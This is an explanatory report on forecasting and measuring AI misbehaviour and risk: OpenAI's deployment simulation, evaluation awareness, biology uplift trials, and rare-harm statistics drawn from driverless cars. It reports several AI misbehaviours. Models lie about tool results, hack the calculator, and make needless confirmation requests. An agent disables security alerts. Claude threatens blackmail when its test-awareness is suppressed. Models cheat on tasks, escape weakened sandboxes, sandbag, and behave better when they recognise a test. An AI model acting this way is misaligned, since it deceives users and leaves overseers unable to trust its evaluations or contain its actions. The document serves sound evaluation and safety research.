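Williams and colleagues tried this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search.

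The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. Like WildChat, the public collection of conversations, it may therefore understate deliberate misuse.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI uses these tests in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

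The best-known result covers the 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), but 13 cases is a small sample.

The two methods differed in five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five were about extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on Challenging Prompts, so the test predicted no change and was counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. The zeros are still a weakness of the test, since extremist replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

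Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each method's forecast was wrong.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
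| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this problem would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

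OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× in its forecasts of misbehaviour rates, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of rates from three releases. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because the published rates for GPT-5.4 imply that assuming no change would have worked about as well, with a median error of about 1.5× and a correlation of 0.87, against the simulation's 0.88. The correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

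On the researchers' own statistical test, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in most of the other categories. The simulation is still useful, because a developer mostly needs a warning when something is about to change.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before they had any results for GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the outcomes, but these forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release. The March forecasts did not do significantly better than either of the simpler methods.

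### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the users and the model were the same, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from chance.

Most of the largest errors appeared in this comparison. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but only forecasts for another release can confirm this.

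Agents are harder to simulate because a coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

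At first, the simulated sessions were easy to tell from real ones. Shown one of each and asked to pick the real one, another model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

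The typical week-to-week variation in rates within one release was also larger than the typical difference between one model and the next, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during this time. A forecast of "20 per 100,000" therefore needs a date and a specified group of users.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat therefore offers a weak check on a developer's claims, using data the developer does not control.

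### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a failure just below this limit could happen almost 500 times a day. Finding rarer failures requires a deliberate search.

The detection limit is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice anything that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 or so GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4. Their evidence that the audit works is a single test, run after GPT-5.1's release, in which the audit would have caught that model's calculator hacking before release. That behaviour was fairly common.

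The comparison with real use can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both rates. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast would still match the rate measured in use. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under study and a close relative of the others. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests advises against using such a grader. For some kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relied on the tested model's written reasoning, so it may miss dishonesty in a model that doesn't write down its intentions.

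Monitoring after release is therefore still necessary, and it can reveal failures that few test designers would think of. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. But monitoring also misses some information. When a safeguard blocks an action, for example, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next.

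### How models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes how the model behaves, the test result is a poor guide to its behavior in use.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

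Spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of those test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

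The simulated conversations came close to the real ones on all of these measures, but GPT-5.2 is no longer a recent model. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as may a simulation if its invented tool responses are inconsistent. Its newer models do seem more aware of being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

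### Does awareness make a model look safer?

Some experiments support the common assumption that a model behaves better when it knows someone is testing it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes an Anthropic study from July 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant in a staged scenario. The model learned that the executive who was about to shut it down was hiding an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but concepts such as "fake" and "made-up" were active inside its network before it replied. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, the model threatened the executive in some runs. Suppressing them might have changed more than the model's awareness of the test, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

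In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one task, chosen because it had been revealing before.

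Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that found the opposite effect. The researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material. A warning in a file can look like a planted instruction, which a model would be right to ignore. However, the wrong guesses may have been more common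 in harder cases, and Hsu and Arnesen say their matching of tests to real situations was approximate.

Better scores on this test still tended to go with better behaviour in real use, so a developer could use the test to choose between two models, but not to say how often either one will ignore a warning. No single correction would work for every test, because awareness of being tested seems to have made models look safer in the tests of blackmail and cheating and less safe in the test of warnings.

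### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave 43% of the transcripts a high score for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this figure from the system card, along with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

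To produce the 43% figure, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was linked to a specific choice or action. Lower scores could include transcripts in which the model recognised the test with no sign that this affected what it did, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model noticed the test.

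cheema's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This makes the 43% very hard to use. Imagine an audit of 1,000 transcripts that finds misbehaviour in 20, with awareness affecting a choice in 430. If the model would have misbehaved in another 43 of them without the awareness, the true rate is 6.3% instead of 2%. If awareness caused half of the 20 failures, because the model treated the situation as a game, the true rate is 1%. The reported figures would be the same in both cases.

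The missing information also affects how to read Anthropic's other results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of this improvement could be due to the newer model recognising the test. But awareness probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well (3.3%) with an awareness figure close to Mythos 5.1's.

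Anthropic acknowledges that models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's Risk Report adds that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). A low score on such a test might therefore not mean that the model lacks the ability.

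Anthropic could partly answer cheema by running part of its audit twice, once as normal and once with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and publishing both rates of misbehaviour. Its blackmail study shows that it has the tools to do this.

### Behaviour on the platform and harm

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only what the model writes or does on the developer's platform. One of the 20 categories covers help with non-violent crime, which would include fraud. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 12.0 such replies per 100,000, very close to the actual rate of 11.4. These replies had been slightly more common with GPT-5.2, at 13.2 per 100,000.

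Nobody can tell from these figures whether victims lost less money, because OpenAI's published comparisons all stop at the model's reply.

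## Does a score for dangerous knowledge show how much a model helps an attacker?

In biology, researchers have studied what people can do with a model's replies, as well as the replies themselves. The worry is that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Developers check for this partly by asking models questions about dangerous biology, and leading models now answer many of them better than specialists do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

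This score doesn't show how much o3 would help an attacker, because the attacker could already use textbooks and search engines. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift should be a core safety metric. A model that repeats instructions found in any library adds almost nothing to the danger, while one that corrects an attacker's mistakes could add a lot even if nothing it writes looks alarming. Developers often hire red teams, people who try to draw harmful answers out of a model, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team reports rarely compare the results with what the same people could do using web search.

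Their proposed measure is a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

U is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, so if 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, U is 2. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, U is infinite, which is treated as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, one lucky participant could trigger that warning. The ratio also doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% both give a U of 2, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 10 successes and the second adds 200. Researchers should therefore publish both success rates along with the ratio.

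The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. If a developer compared each new model with web search plus last year's models, every comparison might show little uplift even as the total help available to attackers kept growing.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

Batalis, a biochemist by training, suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. She gives the example of asking someone to name the capital of Laos. Most people find this much easier if they can choose from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions test geography, but picking the right answer from a list is weaker evidence that someone knows the capital.

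The table applies her questions to four ways of measuring biological risk. The costs are from the METR post by Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial described below.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What people often infer | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks correct answers | The model knows what an attacker would need | About $0.4 million (Virology Capabilities Test); $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) |
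| Expert-graded plans | Experts' scores for a written plan | Someone could carry out the plan | None known |
| Studies with and without the model | The difference in people's results on computer tasks | An attacker would gain as much | None known |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete practical tasks | An attacker could do the laboratory part of an attack | $1.9 million |

A benchmark can cost more than a trial. LAB-Bench cost a million dollars more than the trial, which cost about $12,400 per participant. The big difference is time. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it on each new model. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

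Tests of dangerous knowledge have become less informative as models have improved. Until recently, a company could show that its model knew less than a specialist, which was fairly good evidence that the model couldn't replace one. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a user could do anything dangerous with the answers. A low score can still be reassuring, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

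Righetti suggests running laboratory trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. This makes sense when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it doesn't work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose using past studies to derive a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then applying it to new models. As with other surrogates, this would require results from many studies, and so far there has been only one large laboratory trial.

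### What novices can do at a computer

Studies that compare people working with and without a model measure this more directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Ten people from outside the sciences switched between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and usually did one task each, in one condition.

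Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets that had expert scores, novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet.

This uplift is large, but it is only for answering questions. Some of the test sets list 4 to 10 statements and ask for all the correct ones. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question completely right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements. When people without models score that low, a moderate number of correct answers from people with models can produce a big ratio. The comparison with experts also isn't quite even, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

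The models alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study also test the model alone, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a person contributed anything or simply passed on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of the models. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the models better, even if the models stay the same.

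Safeguards seem to have made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. The study supports the claim that in 2025 a novice could get good answers to hard questions about dangerous biology, but it doesn't show whether the same person could do the laboratory work.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had the same four hours of training in using AI models.

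The trial ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The participants used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much help the models could give, not how well the companies' safeguards worked.

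The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, so the models appeared to make success slightly less likely, but two more successes in the group with models would have given that group the higher rate.

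The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This is suggestive, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could easily be luck.

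Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that models helped people get started, although the 21 results aren't independent, because someone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that very few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome measure they had chosen in advance.

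### How much uplift the trial can rule out

The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues chose how many people to recruit by assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, and nine successes in total are too few for a precise comparison. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

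For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without models, the interval is consistent with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with them. The trial therefore gives no good evidence of large uplift, but it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that, before a study begins, researchers choose the smallest uplift that would worry them, for example a U of 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, they should have to show that the true uplift is below that threshold. With a threshold of 5, the trial's result is good news about novices using mid-2025 models, since the upper limit is well below 5. With a threshold of 2, the same result would be inconclusive.

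Even moderate uplift on each task could matter, because an attacker has to complete several of them. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks, which gives a 0.8% chance of completing all three. Multiplying each chance by 1.42 raises it to 28.4%, and the chance of completing all three rises to 2.3%, nearly three times as high. This calculation assumes that success at each task is independent of success at the others. People who are good at one task are probably good at the others, which would weaken this compounding effect, and the trial's count of people who finished the core tasks shows no sign of it.

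The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project, but might also have more than eight weeks and be more persistent with the models. Forty percent of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although a photograph can help show why an experiment failed. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

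### Would newer models help more?

AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running, according to METR, and many more have followed. By November 2026, nobody seemed to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The best evidence on whether newer models would change the result is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in which the research groups SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the trial's records.

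Many people had taken the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill that people gain only by doing the work. If a lack of that skill was the obstacle, improving the written advice wouldn't help much. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how participants chose materials from a list, a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill. Of the 60 participants who had access to models and requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

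That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate in the practical part of the task was as high as 41%. If all 56 had started correctly, 12 successes would be a rate of 21%. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

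Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written questions much better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with the right materials and method still failed, so better advice wouldn't remove every obstacle.

Forecasters expect only slow change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, biologists and experienced forecasters who had seen the trial's results estimated that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These estimates may be too low, and the forecasters' record gives little reason for confidence in them. Before they knew the results, their median forecasts were far too high, at 27% for the group with models and 12% for the internet group.

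### Expert exercises and Anthropic's thresholds

Trained biologists are also a concern. They need less help than novices, so a model might make the difference between failure and success sooner for them. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test for CB-2, since nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist. Anthropic therefore also has experts work on open problems with the model and has graders score their reports.

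The exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 gave mixed results. In the bacteriophage exercise described earlier, most participants said they had needed the model, but graders gave the reports low marks for feasibility. In a separate exercise involving rare earths, according to system card results quoted by thezvi, 14 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model still made errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant research and treating small variations on existing work as new.

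The feasibility scores are judgements of finished reports, but the other figures are guesses about what people could have done without the model. The novice trial gives a reason to be wary of such guesses. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts can also misjudge how much a model helps. In the forecasting survey, virologists made the least accurate predictions, expecting 40% of novices with models to complete the core tasks. The experts in Anthropic's exercises had direct experience of the task, but only a comparison group could show whether they were right. Another problem with the estimate of 15 days is that a longer report would take longer to reproduce even if it were no more dangerous.

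Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists two uplift trials alongside expert red teaming and automated tests. This mix is sensible because automated tests can cover many topics, while an uplift trial can show whether any of the model's knowledge is useful to someone.

thezvi, who objected that Anthropic hadn't said what score would cross the CB-2 threshold, describes such decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes". He worries that scores will keep rising a little with each model until one of them is dangerous, without any single result looking like a reason to act.

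Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 partly answers him and partly supports his concern. The company says the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to disqualify Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. That gives some idea in words of what would have to change. But Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and many modest differences can add up to a large one. The definition can also change, since Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes.

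A developer could commit to a score in advance. For example, it could treat a model as having crossed the threshold if two independent teams produce reports that graders rate 7 out of 10 or higher for feasibility. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how often a plan rated 7 would work. It would still be an improvement, because outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to it, and the developer would have to explain any change.

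The decision affects who can use a model and what safeguards it has. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, the version with strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. The exercises with Mythos therefore give an idea of what an attacker could do if Fable's safeguards failed.

### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

Parry and colleagues tried to connect laboratory results to the harm itself. They surveyed 77 people (30 experienced forecasters with good records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). They asked for the probability that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results.

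They also asked respondents to estimate this probability if a later trial found much more uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%. The respondents therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of a major outbreak. The risk would plausibly grow by less than the uplift because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices or AI.

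These estimates are opinions, and the event is too rare for anyone to check them by counting cases. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though this could reflect a wish to agree as well as better information.

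Even rough estimates like these could help a developer set a threshold. A developer that considered a doubling of outbreak risk unacceptable could require stronger safeguards if a laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. It would need to have those safeguards ready before the trial ended. Righetti notes that recent filters for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started work only after the result might have to leave a dangerous model in use or withdraw it.

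## How can a very rare harm be measured?

The people who forecast the risk of a major outbreak had almost no past cases to count. Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever a test finds no failures. If a model completes 1,000 test conversations without failing, its developer needs to know how often it could still fail in real use.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate per conversation. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, we can set this chance to 5%:

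(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

If a harm never occurs in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials without the harm would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For 99% confidence, the upper bound is 4.6/n.

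After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.3%. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week with the model, a rate of 0.3% means 3.6 million failures a week.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week it allows among 1.2 billion conversations |
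|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 360 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

To show that failures happen no more than about once a week, the developer would need to run a test as large as three weeks of everyone's use and see no failures. Nobody would want that much certainty about rude replies, but one failure a week might be far too many when the failure is helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

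These bounds also assume that the test conversations match real use, are independent of each other, and reveal every failure. If the 1,000 conversations are 50 scripts with 20 rewordings each, and the rewordings of a script always pass or fail together, then n is 50 and the upper bound is about 6%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the sample contains no conversations of some kind, such as a week-long exchange with a suicidal user, a clean result gives no bound on the failure rate for that kind.

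Testers can also deliberately search for failures, as OpenAI does for behaviour too rare for its simulation to measure. This is a much faster way to discover that a failure is possible, but it gives no estimate of how often users will encounter it.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Car makers faced this problem before AI developers did. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the death rate on American roads, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. If a company's cars drove that far without a death, it could claim with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an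 hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

A good car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A car with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Accuracy to within 5% takes about 141 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's own estimates of the miles needed range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, and they conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars,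 How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many self-driving cars are already on the road.

The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in an email quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). If the company updates the software after 200 million miles, it has to argue that those miles still count as evidence. AI developers have a bigger problem, because a new model may behave quite differently from the one it replaces.

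### Why injuries can be compared sooner

In 2013, American roads had about 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the number of deaths. By the rule of three, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car was no worse than human drivers on injuries.

Every large fleet has some injuries, and with enough crashes researchers can compare the rates directly. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, and their study was still awaiting peer review in July 2026. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. For comparison, they used police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas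 and years, excluding motorways.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crashes expected in 50 million miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes serious enough to report | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 203 |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 75 |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 89% lower, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is very weak evidence that it has a lower fatal crash rate, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance and would have had a 33% chance of being in none. The rule of three gives an upper bound for Waymo of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of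 2.2.

Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), reached a similar result for the first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were in 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and suspected serious injuries were down 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Both studies rely on Waymo for the mileage, since no national rule requires companies to report it.

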